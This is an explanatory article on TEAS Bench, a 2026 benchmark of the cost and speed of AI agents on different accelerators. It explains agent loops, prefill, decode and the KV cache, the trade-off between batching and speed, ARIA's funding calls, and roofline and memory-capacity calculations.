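# TEAS Bench: measuring the cost and speed of AI agents on different hardware

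## What TEAS Bench is and the terms needed to follow it

TEAS is a benchmark, or standard test, of computer hardware for running AI agents. It measures what the agents' work costs on a given machine and how long it takes. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh, at EPCC (the university's supercomputing centre) and at Imperial College London announced it on 1 September 2026, along with TEASBench, the software suite that runs the tests and analyses the results. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded the work. EPCC's announcement, *TEAS Bench* (2026), presents the benchmark as a guide that should help people who use, buy, operate or design such hardware to see which machine suits a given model, budget and need for speed, rather than as a ranking.

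TEAS Bench measures inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Large-scale inference needs an accelerator, a chip built to do many calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processor, or GPU, and most data-centre GPUs come from NVIDIA or AMD.

In AI, "benchmark" more often means a test of a model's ability. The Belgian research institute imec measured both ability and speed in *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, a trial of coding agents on shared machines. The openly available model GLM-5.2 solved 63.3% of a set of 64 programming tasks, a score that should be about the same on any chip that runs the model correctly. imec also found that GLM-5.2, on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, took about three times as long per task as Anthropic's commercial coding agent once eight sessions shared the server. This result depends on the server, its software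 and the load on it.

TEAS tests hardware and does not score it on the intelligence of the model it runs. Its builders use accuracy only to check that a run finished cleanly, because a run that breaks off early or produces nonsense can look both fast and cheap. *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a test called AgentX that separates hardware performance from model quality more sharply. AgentX replaces the text of recorded sessions with synthetic text of the same length, so there is no answer to grade.

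### One bug, three turns

A language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software sends the model a prompt, carries out any command the model writes in reply (a "tool call"), adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The loop ends when the model replies with a message to the user and no further command. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

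Suppose such an agent needs three turns to fix an invoicing program whose totals are a penny short. A turn here is one call to the model plus the tool run that follows, though Bolin uses the word for the whole exchange from the user's request to the final reply. The numbers below are invented but realistic in size.

In the first turn, the prompt contains the agent's standing instructions, a list of its tools and the user's complaint, 20,000 tokens in all. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a part of a word; NVIDIA gives about 0.75 English words per token as a rough guide. The accelerator first processes the entire prompt at once, which produces the first token of the reply. This phase is called prefill. The model then writes the rest of the reply one token at a time, with each new token depending on all the earlier ones. This phase is called decode. Here the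 reply is a 100-token request to see the file that adds up the invoices.

During decode, the accelerator stores intermediate results for each token it has processed. Without them, it would have to work through the whole text again for every new token, which would be very slow. This store is called the KV cache, after "key" and "value", two sets of numbers that the model computes for each token. As imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains, every decode step reads the cache and adds an entry to it, so the cache grows with the conversation and each step takes slightly longer than the last.

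An ordinary processor, a CPU, then runs the command to open the file, which takes a tenth of a second. The file is 3,000 tokens long. The prompt for the second turn contains the old prompt, the model's 100 tokens and the file, for a total of 23,100 tokens. The accelerator has already processed the first 20,000. If their KV cache is still in memory, prefill only has to process the last 3,100. Reusing the cache this way is called prefix caching. The model finds a rounding error and writes 400 tokens, containing a corrected function and a command to run the program's tests. The tests take five seconds on the CPU and print a 1,500-token report.

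The third prompt is therefore 25,000 tokens long. The tests have passed, so the model writes 150 tokens telling the user this, and the loop stops.

Over the three turns the agent sent 68,100 tokens of input, but with prefix caching the accelerator had to process only 25,000 of them. The saving grows during a session because, as Bolin points out, the work increases with the square of the conversation's length without reuse, but only in proportion to it with reuse. In imec's account of coding agents, up to 98% of input tokens come from the cache. Reuse works only where the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Bolin recalls a bug in Codex that made the cached results useless by listing some tools in an inconsistent order from one request to the next. The cache also takes up memory. While the CPU runs the tests, the agent's cache must either stay in space that other agents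 could use, move to slower memory, or be discarded, in which case the accelerator must do the prefill again.

The size of recorded agent sessions varies by source. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and the services that run them, generated its sessions by having three open models fix issues in public code. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* reports a mean input of about 27,000 tokens and tool delays from under 0.1 seconds to 5 seconds, with a median of about one second. SemiAnalysis used volunteers' sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, kept only those with at least 20 requests, and found a median request of 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Some of the difference arises because Artificial Analysis cut its sessions to fit the context limits of the models under test. Agents read far more than they write in both sets, but a machine short of memory could perform well on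 the first set and still perform badly on the second.

### How long an answer takes

Two delays make up the wait for a model's reply. The time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first token of the answer, and covers prefill along with any queueing and network delay. The time per output token is the average gap between the tokens after that. Together they give the response time:

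response time = time to first token + time per output token × (output tokens − 1)

The subtraction is needed because the first token has already arrived when the second delay begins. NVIDIA's *Metrics* and *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a working draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, define the quantities the same way.

Let the accelerator in the example prefill 10,000 tokens per second and take 20 milliseconds (0.02 seconds) per output token, with no queue and no network delay. In the second turn the first token arrives after 0.31 seconds and the other 399 take 7.98 seconds, which makes 8.29. The whole repair looks like this:

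| Turn | Tokens to prefill | Output tokens | Time to first token | Remaining tokens | Response time | Tool wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 100 | 2.00 s | 1.98 s | 3.98 s | 0.10 s |
| 2 | 3,100 | 400 | 0.31 s | 7.98 s | 8.29 s | 5.00 s |
| 3 | 1,900 | 150 | 0.19 s | 2.98 s | 3.17 s | none |

The user waits 20.54 seconds, 15.44 for the model and 5.10 for tools. Without prefix caching, the total would be 24.85 seconds. An accelerator that decoded twice as fast would cut the wait from 20.54 seconds to about 14, but it would not shorten the time spent on tools, whose share would rise from a quarter to more than a third. This is the practical reason to time the whole system, including the CPU, as TEAS Bench does.

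It also shows how two honest testers can publish different numbers for one run. Gaikwad distinguishes between the bare engine that runs the model, the service around it (logins, queues and safety filters), and a compound system that also includes the tools. A tester who timed only the engine would report 15.44 seconds for the repair, while one who timed the compound system would report 20.54 seconds. Gaikwad's draft forbids directly comparing measurements taken at different levels.

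Even the time per output token depends on the tool used to measure it. NVIDIA warns that some tools include the first token's delay in the average and others leave it out. The difference hardly matters for a long answer, but most of an agent's turns have a long prompt and a short reply. In the first turn of the repair, which follows that pattern, including the delay would raise the average from 20 to about 40 milliseconds.

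### Why cheaper tokens mean slower answers

Running one agent alone on a machine, as described so far, is expensive. To produce each token, the accelerator has to fetch billions of model parameters from memory. Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which reduce this load by using only some of their parameters for each token. GLM-5, for example, has 744 billion parameters. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a single request still requires the chips to fetch about 42 GB of them per token at one byte per parameter, or roughly 6% of the total.

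The remedy is to serve several agents at once. The number of agents a system serves at the same time is its concurrency. In each decode step, the accelerator can fetch the parameters once and use them to write one token for every agent in the group, or "batch". The step usually takes only a little longer than it would for a single agent, but it produces several times as many tokens. Part of the extra time goes to reading the KV caches, since each agent has its own.

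*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes a rent of $2 an hour for an H100, an NVIDIA GPU of an earlier generation than the B200. As a rough example, suppose one agent alone on that chip receives a token every 20 milliseconds, which is 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour, at a cost of about $11 per million. If 32 agents share the chip and each step lengthens to 32 milliseconds, each agent's speed drops to about 31 tokens a second, and a 400-token reply takes nearly 13 seconds instead of eight. But the chip's throughput, the work it completes per second, rises from 50 tokens a second to 1,000, and the cost falls to about 56 cents per million tokens.

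Measured systems show the same tradeoff, and it is often steeper. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from roughly 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut the output of each GPU about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

The trade-off also has limits at large batch sizes. Erdil shows, for the simple case of one chip and short prompts, that there is a batch size at which fetching the parameters and doing the arithmetic take equally long. Beyond that size, adding requests slows every request without lowering the cost per token. Long prompts also limit the gains from batching, because the caches come to make up most of the data the chip has to read. When imec doubled the number of coding agents on a server with four NVIDIA H200 GPUs from 32 to 64, total output rose by only 24%, from 1,381 to 1,717 tokens per second, and the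 agents took longer to finish their tasks. NVIDIA notes that total output can fall past saturation.

A machine's speed and cost per token therefore vary along a curve, from slow answers with cheap tokens to quick answers with expensive ones, and the curves of two machines can cross. SemiAnalysis published such a case in August 2026, from a test in which every request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Eight B200 GPUs ran TileRT, a program built for speed that serves one request at a time. The single user received 340 tokens per second, and each GPU processed 160 tokens per second, including input. A rack of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips with conventional software served twelve users at once. Each user received 154 tokens per second, and each GPU processed about 240.

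Someone building a voice assistant would want the first system, while someone with a thousand bugs to fix overnight would probably want the second, depending on what each chip costs to rent. The two systems also differed in software and in the numerical precision of the model, so the results can't be attributed to the chips alone.

"There is no single winner to crown", the TEAS researchers write, and on this evidence they are right to avoid a single score. SemiAnalysis recommends that buyers first decide how fast each user's tokens must arrive, then compare machines at that speed. At 150 tokens per second, the GB300 rack did one and a half times as much work per GPU, but it was not an option for a buyer who needed 300, since the fastest result in SemiAnalysis' data before TileRT was 181.

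## Who commissioned TEAS and what its builders say it measures

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder that the UK Parliament established in January 2023, paid for TEAS through its Scaling Compute programme. The programme, launched in 2024, mainly funds the invention of new hardware and aims to make AI hardware more than 1,000 times cheaper. It began with £50 million and 12 projects, according to Sykes in *New collaboration to transform the performance and sustainability of AI models*, an Imperial College London news article. Its budget has since grown to nearly £100 million, according to ARIA's programme home page, *Scaling Compute*.

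Some of the projects try to compute with physical effects that ordinary chips suppress, such as noise. Others look for better ways to move data between chips, or build software that simulates large systems before anyone pays to manufacture them. ARIA also wants to achieve the savings without relying heavily on the most advanced chip factories.

ARIA set its baseline for a thousandfold saving by plotting the time and money needed to train three models from MLPerf, an industry body's set of standard AI tests. But that baseline shifts as commercial costs change. Suppose a training run costs £1 million on commercial chips in 2024, and a research team promises hardware that will do it for £1,000 in 2027. If commercial costs halve every year, the same run will cost £125,000 on commercial chips by 2027, and the new hardware will be only 125 times cheaper. ARIA therefore needed someone to keep measuring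 commercial chips.

### Two calls for a benchmarking team

ARIA first advertised this work on 12 June 2024 in a call for proposals, *Scaling compute* (2024), which offered up to £1 million to one or two teams. The teams would measure how long commercial accelerators took to train the MLPerf models, and to what accuracy, then combine those results with a model of what the hardware costs to make and run. The work did not include inference. After three years, a final report would compare commercial hardware with the technologies ARIA had funded.

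By the following February the plan looked dated, and Suraj Bramhavar, the programme's director, explained why in *Moving Targets in AI* (2025). ARIA had built its targets around pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, partly because companies were already giving inference plenty of attention. Then OpenAI released models that improve their answers by working through long chains of reasoning before responding, which moves some of the computing from training to inference. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on cheaper ways to train models much larger than GPT-3, the "large" model in ARIA's targets. Bramhavar thought much of the press had misreported the size of DeepSeek's savings, but he took the episode as proof that a baseline can quickly go out of date.

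The essay admits that ARIA had failed to specify, or predict, that the work of making a model capable would split into pre-training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and repeated inference, each with different demands on hardware. Bramhavar asked the funded teams whether ARIA should replace its cost target with a hardware specification, such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred cost. They argued that specifications leave out too much and that cost, if fully counted, matters more than any other single measure in determining whether a technology leaves the laboratory.

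With a single agent, for example, decode consists mostly of fetching parameters, so a chip that did twice as much arithmetic per watt might not generate tokens any faster. That would show up in the cost per finished task but not on a specification sheet.

ARIA opened a second call, ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2025), the day after the date on Bramhavar's essay. The essay's plan to "onboard a team" suggests that the first call had not left ARIA with one. The terms had changed a good deal:

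| | June 2024 call | February 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to £1 million | Up to £2 million |
| Awards | One or two | One |
| What to measure | Training of MLPerf models | Pre-training, fine-tuning and inference of leading current models |
| Period | First three years of the programme | May 2025 to September 2027 |
| Output | A report every six months | Reports and code every quarter |
| Ownership | ARIA | Open licences |

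The change in ownership matters most to outsiders. ARIA would have owned whatever the team produced under the first call, but the second required the team to release its software under the MIT and Apache 2 licences and everything else under a Creative Commons licence. These licences let anyone, including companies, reuse the work.

ARIA said it wanted a service rather than a research project. The team would choose models, apply the optimisations that good engineers already use, measure the results on commercial hardware and, where appropriate, extrapolate to larger systems. The optimisations matter because any new chip looks better than it should when compared with a badly tuned commercial system. ARIA also intended to judge applicants on how thoroughly they would model hardware costs, including the links between chips, cooling and energy.

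Neither Bramhavar's essay nor the second call mentions agents. ARIA has since described the history a little differently. Its article *Scaling Compute* (10 September 2026) says that ARIA introduced "continuous benchmarking" as models became more interactive and agentic. It also gives the original goal as a thousandfold cut in the cost of *running* large-scale AI, whereas the June 2024 call refers to the cost of *training* it. The interest in agents therefore seems to have come after the commission, from either ARIA or the builders. Covering agents makes the benchmark useful to far more people, since few organisations train a large model from scratch and a great many run agents.

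### Whether TEAS is the work ARIA ordered

TEAS is probably the project funded through the 2025 call, but the documents don't confirm it. EPCC states that ARIA funded TEAS under Scaling Compute, but does not mention the call, a contract or a sum. TEAS fits the call's description because it measures inference on commercial chips, has a cost model and uses open code, and it was released within the period the call set. But ARIA names no winner in its *Scaling Compute* archive of past calls, and does not mention TEAS in the September article, which appeared nine days after EPCC's announcement. The call barred publicity about the award without ARIA's written consent, which may partly explain these omissions.

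The programme's name doesn't settle the matter, because Scaling Compute also funds another project at two of the same universities. ARIA's list of projects funded by *Scaling Compute* includes a simulator from Imperial, Edinburgh and Cambridge. Sykes puts that award at £4.5 million over three years and says it aims to find new ways to measure and improve the performance of the most capable models. The simulator is meant to predict the effect of changing a component, while TEAS runs tests on existing machines. Still, TEAS could have used people or code from the simulator project.

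If TEAS is the product of the 2025 call, its funding ends in September 2027, a year after its release. A benchmark like this loses value quickly once nobody adds new chips, models and prices, and EPCC does not say who would pay for that afterwards. On the call's timetable, the team would also have delivered about five rounds of reports and code before September 2026. Bramhavar had promised quarterly reports to researchers worldwide, but under the call the team was to deliver them directly to ARIA and the other funded teams. ARIA may therefore hold a longer record of measurements than the announcement suggests.

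### A possible user in the same programme

The Scaling Inference Lab, which ARIA set up to test unproven hardware in complete working systems, needs measurements like these. ARIA has put £50 million into the Lab and the UK government has added £20 million. CommonAI, a community interest company (a British legal form for businesses with a social purpose), runs it. The Lab plans to build a new rack of equipment every six months, each containing one unproven technology, and let real users run AI models on it. ARIA wants to compare each rack with existing commercial systems.

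TEAS was built to evaluate hardware like the first racks. In one, engineers split a model into stages and give each chip one stage, to test whether cheap or older GPUs can perform usefully this way. Another combines different kinds of accelerator and assigns each the work that suits it. Whether either design is worthwhile depends on how much a finished task costs and how long it takes, compared with the same task on an ordinary GPU server.

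Another rack uses processors from Lumai, a company that computes with light. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute* page on the Lab, the technology cuts data-centre power by 90% and makes processing 50 times faster. These figures mean little without details of the chip, model and load used for comparison. TEAS could supply that information, though neither the Lab's page nor the September article mentions it.

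The Lab would have to be careful about which costs it compared. TEAS uses rental and purchase prices, but ARIA has asked its research teams for the expected cost of manufacturing and powering their inventions. Suppose a GPU sells for $30,000 but costs $6,000 to make, and a research team estimates that it could make an equally fast device for $600. The new device would look 50 times cheaper against the GPU's price, but only ten times cheaper against its manufacturing cost. The difference is the GPU maker's margin, and the new device's maker would presumably want a margin too.

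### Natural workloads and the wait for tools

EPCC lists five features that set TEAS apart. The first is that it runs prompts at "variable, natural lengths", including tasks where an agent uses tools, and times the whole system rather than just the accelerator.

Input and output lengths matter because prefill and decode make different demands on a chip. On a fixed-length test of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, the example accelerator from the invoice repair would take 0.80 seconds for prefill and 19.98 seconds for the remaining output tokens. Prefill would make up about 4% of the response time, compared with half in the first turn of the repair. A buyer who saw only the fixed-length result could reasonably dismiss a new chip with double the prefill speed, because it would finish that request only 2% sooner, even though it would cut the repair's first turn by a quarter.

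Real coding agents can have even more input relative to output. *AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark from Imperial, Cambridge and Oxford, drew on sessions in which the median request had about 10,000 input tokens and 32 output tokens.

A drawback of natural workloads is that they change as agents and models do. EPCC says that TEAS's workloads are "versioned", so a buyer should be able to tell whether two results came from the same set of tasks. It does not explain whether a live agent works through each task or the software replays a recorded session. The builders want to check that a run "finished cleanly", which suggests live agents, since a replay would not deviate from what was recorded. Live runs are closer to what a user would experience, but the agent may take six turns on one machine and nine on another, so some of the difference in time would have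 nothing to do with the hardware.

TEAS also splits the time of a run into model compute and tool wait. For the invoice repair, these would be 15.44 seconds and 5.10 seconds. The split would help a buyer decide what to upgrade. A CPU that ran the program's tests in half the time would save 2.5 seconds, and it might well cost less than an accelerator with twice the prefill speed, which would save 1.25 seconds.

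The split is harder to interpret when many agents share one machine. If 32 agents each spend a quarter of their time waiting for tools, at any moment about eight are waiting and the other 24 are using the accelerator or queueing for it, so it stays busy. Tool wait therefore delays the user without necessarily wasting the owner's money, although the waiting agents' KV caches may still take up memory. An agent in the queue is neither computing nor waiting for a tool. If TEAS counted queueing as model compute, an overloaded machine would appear to have a slow chip. EPCC doesn't say how TEAS counts queueing or how many agents share a machine during a test.

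### One cost model, and energy still to measure

The second feature is what EPCC calls CAP (cost, accuracy and performance) profiling. MoE-CAP, an earlier Edinburgh benchmark for mixture-of-experts models, uses the same three letters. For every configuration, TEAS is supposed to track throughput, latency (delay, such as the time to first token), energy efficiency and cost together, with one cost model that covers both renting and buying.

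Tracking these together prevents a common kind of selective reporting. A manufacturer can advertise its chip's throughput with a hundred users alongside its response time with one, although no customer can get both at once. If TEAS takes all its figures from the same run, a buyer can see what speed comes at what price.

A single cost model has a similar benefit. A company that needs a machine for six weeks will look at the hourly rent, while a university that can keep one busy for years will spread the purchase price over its hours of use. The two may rightly choose different chips. TEAS would let them start from the same measurements and would apply the same assumptions to every manufacturer's hardware. The quality of the results depends on those assumptions, but the announcement does not include any of them. It gives no rents, purchase prices, electricity price or working life for a machine,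 and no estimate of how much of the time a purchased machine would be in use.

Energy is the least settled part of TEAS. EPCC includes energy efficiency among the quantities that TEAS tracks now, but also lists "measured energy metrics" as future work. The present figures are most likely estimates, perhaps based on each machine's rated power. That would be a sensible start, but it could rank machines in the wrong order. Suppose two servers each complete 1,000 tasks an hour. The first is rated at 10 kilowatts but draws 6, and the second is rated at 8 but draws 7. Based on the ratings, the first would use 10 watt-hours per task and the second 8, but a power meter would show 6 for the first and 7 for the second. Until TEAS has measured figures, a small difference in energy is not a good reason to choose one machine over another.

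### What the accuracy check can and cannot catch

EPCC gives two accounts of how TEAS uses accuracy, and they are hard to reconcile. The research team says that TEAS "shows the cost, performance, and accuracy trade-off", and accuracy is the A in CAP. But according to the list of features, accuracy is used "solely to verify that a run finished cleanly", and accuracy is not among the quantities that CAP profiling tracks.

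Catching broken runs is useful, but showing a trade-off requires knowing how much accuracy a buyer gives up for a given saving.

This trade-off exists even when every chip runs the same model. Engineers often round a model's parameters to fewer digits so that the chip has less data to fetch and writes tokens faster, but the rounding can make the model slightly worse. Suppose agents on chip A cost $1.00 per attempted task and solve 64% of them, while agents on chip B, with coarser rounding, cost $0.90 and solve 56%. Chip B is 10% cheaper per attempt, but each solved task costs $1.61 on chip B and $1.56 on chip A, and the user of chip B also has more failures to deal with. If both chips passed the check and TEAS published only the cost per attempt, a buyer would pick the wrong chip.

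TEAS may publish an accuracy figure beside each cost without ranking chips by accuracy. That would fit both statements and let a buyer do the calculation above. EPCC does not say whether TEAS does this, or how far accuracy can fall before a run fails the check.

The number of tasks limits what any such check can detect. EPCC plans to increase "sample counts per configuration", which implies that the present counts are smaller than the builders would like. If agents solve 60% of 64 tasks, the number imec used, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so a fall of eight points, as in the example, could easily be luck. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,000 tasks. With small samples, using accuracy only to catch outright failures is defensible, and the term "accuracy trade-off" overstates what the data could show.

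Small samples affect the speed and cost figures too. Agent tasks vary greatly in length, with some ending after three turns and others taking dozens. If the standard deviation of task times is as large as their average, then an average over 100 tasks has a margin of about 20% either way. Cost per task has the same margin, since it is mostly time multiplied by an hourly price. Giving both chips the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because a long task is likely to be long on both. Even so, a buyer who sees a 10% difference between two chips needs to know how many tasks it is based on and whether "samples" means different tasks or repeats of the same one, information the announcement does not include.

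### Newer chips beside NVIDIA and AMD

TEAS covers data-centre GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD, as well as accelerators from two smaller companies, Tenstorrent and Cerebras. For a buyer, this range of hardware may be the most valuable of the five features. Independent tests of NVIDIA GPUs are easy to find, but someone considering an unfamiliar chip often has little besides the maker's own figures, for models and settings that the maker chose.

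It is also the hardest feature to deliver fairly. A new chip may have good circuits and immature software, and a test of the whole system can't separate the two. That is acceptable for someone buying this month, who must use the current software, but the result is a poor guide to how the chip will perform in a year. The makers may also support different models. A chip that runs only a small model cannot be compared with one that runs a large model, and EPCC does not say whether all four companies' hardware runs the same models. It promises a comparison "without generation bias" but does not define the phrase, which may mean that TEAS neither favours the newest chips nor excludes older ones.

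Some of the parties have an interest in the outcome. ARIA's programme exists to find alternatives to today's dominant hardware. On the Lab's page, Tenstorrent's chief architect describes working with ARIA on an open design for AI racks, and a head of research at AMD also offers support. EPCC operates four Cerebras CS-3 systems, according to *World's largest AI chip installed in Scotland* (Villegas, 2025). The announcement does not say whether TEAS ran on them. These interests are not evidence of bias, and access to unusual machines is a good reason to have a supercomputing centre on the team, but they do mean that outsiders should be able to check the results.

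EPCC also claims that TEAS will show "exactly what frontier AI inference costs", which suggests a wider audience than the people TEAS can help, who run open models on hardware they rent or own. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable models, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release theirs for others to run. Anyone who uses a closed model through its maker's service pays the listed price and doesn't choose the chip. ARIA's 2025 call asked for models that had available code and data and would fit on modestly sized hardware.

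### Open pipelines and missing results

EPCC also says that anyone can run the tests from start to finish with open pipelines, the chain of programs that starts the model, gives it the tasks, records the times and works out the costs. Buyers could then check the published numbers and adapt the tests to their own circumstances. For example, a hospital could replace the standard tasks with its own documents, and a company that had negotiated a lower rent could enter it in the cost model to see whether the best choice changed.

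Even when the code is published, a result isn't confirmed until someone else runs the code on the same kind of machine. That is easy to arrange for a common GPU and much harder for a wafer-sized processor, so results for the newest chips, which have the fewest independent figures, will probably take the longest to confirm. EPCC lists "fostering independent reproduction" as future work, so its phrase "proven, not just reported" describes an aim.

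The announcement links to further material on TEAS but contains no measurements. It names four chip companies but no particular chip, model or task. It therefore gives no support for the research team's statement that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same." The statement is plausible, and SemiAnalysis' test of two systems showed how the better choice can depend on the speed a user needs. But to justify "rarely", the team would have to run several models on a range of chips and count how often the cheapest chip for a model was also the fastest. The count would also depend on the load, since a chip that is cheapest with 32 agents may not be cheapest with one.

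## What calculation predicts about agents on different chips

A chip's data sheet and a model's dimensions are enough to predict a good deal about how the chip will run agents. The calculations take a few minutes and work even for chips that nobody has installed yet. They also give a stronger reason to benchmark with agent workloads than EPCC does, since EPCC says only that fixed-length benchmarking "falls short" once models use tools.

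### Two limits on a chip's speed

A chip running a language model fetches numbers from memory and does arithmetic on them. The two activities overlap, so the time for each step is roughly the longer of the two:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline model, after the shape of its graph. A chip's speed rises with the number of operations it performs per byte, then levels off at the chip's arithmetic limit. Arithmetic is usually measured in FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOPs per second.

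NVIDIA's H100 has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and can read 3,352 GB of memory per second. Dividing one by the other gives the point where the two limits meet:

989 × 10¹² ÷ (3,352 × 10⁹) ≈ 295 operations per byte

Below 295, faster arithmetic would not help because the arithmetic units already spend part of their time waiting for data, while above 295 the same is true of more bandwidth because arithmetic is the limit. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes software for modelling AI hardware, gives the same figure and places most language-model inference below it.

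LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example, is an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, which occupy 16 GB at two bytes each. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion operations. When an H100 decodes for a single agent, it needs 4.8 milliseconds per token to fetch the parameters and less than 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. In prefill, it can use each parameter it fetches for every token in the prompt, so with a long prompt the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching.

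The same sums for three generations of NVIDIA chip, using specifications from Lau and colleagues and imec, give these upper limits for LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Chip | Peak arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Dividing line (operations per byte) | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode, one agent (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 1,555 | 201 | 19,500 | 97 |
| H100 | 989 | 3,352 | 295 | 61,800 | 210 |
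| B200 | 2,250 | 8,000 | 281 | 140,600 | 500 |

Replacing an A100 with an H100 should triple the speed of prefill but only about double the speed of decode.

### Operational intensity

Zhao and Liu (2026) use two quantities in *Heterogeneous Computing* to describe what agents require of a chip. AgentPerfBench, the benchmark by Lau and colleagues, adopts both quantities. Zhao is its last author, so the two papers are not independent support for each other. Zhao also works at Imperial College London, one of the institutions behind TEAS.

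The first quantity, operational intensity (OI), is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a matrix of parameters by a matrix of data about the tokens. For one such multiplication,

OI = 2mdL ÷ [b × (md + dL + mL)]

where

- L is the number of tokens that the chip processes together;
- d is how many numbers represent each token before the multiplication;
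- m is how many represent it afterwards;
- b is the number of bytes per number, which is 2 at 16-bit precision.

The numerator counts one multiplication and one addition per token for each of the m × d parameters. The denominator counts the bytes the chip moves to read the parameters (md numbers), read the token data (dL) and write the result (mL). Zhao and Liu's formula omits b, which Lau and colleagues add to convert numbers into bytes.

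Processing a single token with one of LLaMA-3.1-8B's 4,096 by 4,096 matrices has an intensity of about 1. The intensity is 171 for a prompt of 187 tokens, the median for chat in AgentPerfBench, and 1,700 for a prompt of 9,995 tokens, the median for its coding agents. The H100's dividing line falls at about 345 tokens, so with the same chip and model, the median chat prompt is below the line and the median coding-agent prompt is far above it.

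In decode, each agent contributes one token per step, so L is the number of agents in the batch. With 80 agents the intensity is 77, and reaching the dividing line would take about 345 agents. Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, sends each token to four of its 32 "experts", or blocks of parameters. In a batch of 64 agents, each expert handles only eight tokens on average, so the chip does much less computation with each parameter it fetches.

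Batching doesn't help with reading the agents' separate KV caches. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) derives a formula that gives this work an intensity of four operations per byte for LLaMA-3.1-8B, whether the batch contains one agent or a hundred. As the caches make up more of the data a chip has to read, the chip's arithmetic speed matters less.

### Capacity footprint

Zhao and Liu's second quantity, capacity footprint (CF), is the memory each request needs. For one layer of a model,

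CF = b × (2dL + md ÷ B)

Here B is the number of requests that share the parameters, and L is the length of the whole conversation, including everything in the cache. The first term is the KV cache, with a factor of two for keys and values. The second term is each request's share of the parameters.

The formula overstates the cache for most current models, which store fewer keys and values than it assumes. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads, the parts of a layer that look back at earlier tokens, but they share eight sets of keys and values with 128 numbers each. Its cache therefore needs

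32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 dimensions × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

A session of 32,768 tokens takes up about 4.3 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, of which the parameters fill 16, so the remaining 64 GB holds 14 such sessions. Lau and colleagues calculate a slightly larger cache and also arrive at 14:

| Conversation length (tokens) | Cache per session | Sessions that fit on one H100 |
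|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.075 GB | about 850 |
| 8,000 | 1.14 GB | about 56 |
| 32,000 | 4.43 GB | about 14 |
| 128,000 | 17.7 GB | about 3 |

Long conversations also slow the sessions that do fit. With 14 agents at 32,768 tokens each, every decode step reads 76 GB, which takes an H100 at least 23 milliseconds and limits each agent to 44 tokens per second. With 14 chats of 512 tokens each, a step reads 17 GB and each user could receive nearly 200 tokens per second, so a speed test on short chats would not show this slowdown.

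Agents reach these lengths because their prompts grow with every turn, which Zhao and Liu call the "snowballing effect". They cite studies in which an agent exchanges messages with its environment 20 to 30 times per task, and they report that a coding agent's context can reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes exceeds a million. Lau and colleagues give a maximum of 120,000 tokens for a long coding session. An H100 running a model with the same cache size per token as LLaMA-3.1-8B could hold one session of 300,000 tokens or four of 120,000.

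Recorded sessions vary just as much in length. On the same assumptions, an H100 would hold 18 sessions at the 27,000-token mean in Artificial Analysis' recordings, but three at SemiAnalysis' median of 142,016. TEAS runs its workloads at "natural context lengths", but those lengths depend on which agents its builders chose.

The choice of model matters too. According to Singh, Llama-3-70B needs 327,680 bytes of cache per token, and its 140 GB of parameters don't fit on one H100. DeepSeek-V2, which compresses the keys and values it stores, needs 69,120 bytes per token, about half as much as the far smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B. A chip with little memory might therefore do well in a benchmark that used DeepSeek-V2's design and badly in one that used Llama's.

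Zhao and Liu consider memory capacity the missing dimension of the roofline model. They observe that a chip serving language models can use little of its arithmetic speed and bandwidth at the same time, which the roofline model doesn't account for. Their formulas don't quite prove that limited capacity is the cause, since a chip decoding for even one agent should in theory read memory at full speed. But limited capacity could easily be the cause with agents, because sessions waiting for tools fill the memory with their caches and leave room for too few others to keep the chip busy.

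### The case for splitting the work between chips

Lau and colleagues calculated the operational intensity of whole workloads for LLaMA-3.1-8B on one H100 serving 80 requests at a time. Chat reached 181, below the dividing line of 295. Agents that operate a graphical interface reached 886 and terminal agents 1,809. Coding agents reached 2,409, about 13 times the figure for chat.

These totals combine two phases, prefill and decode. For coding agents, prefill has an intensity of 2,208 and decode 78, a 28-fold gap. For chat, the figures are 634 and 78, an eightfold gap. Decode intensity is the same in both because it depends on the number of requests in the batch, while prefill intensity is higher for agents because they send longer prompts. One chip therefore has to alternate between prefill, which needs fast arithmetic, and decode, which needs fast memory.

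Lau and colleagues conclude that agents are well suited to "disaggregation", in which some chips do the prefill and others the decode. Zhao and Liu think it should be the default. *MemExplorer* (2026), a study of memory designs for agents, gives another reason to mix hardware: no single type of memory has both the capacity and the bandwidth that the two phases need.

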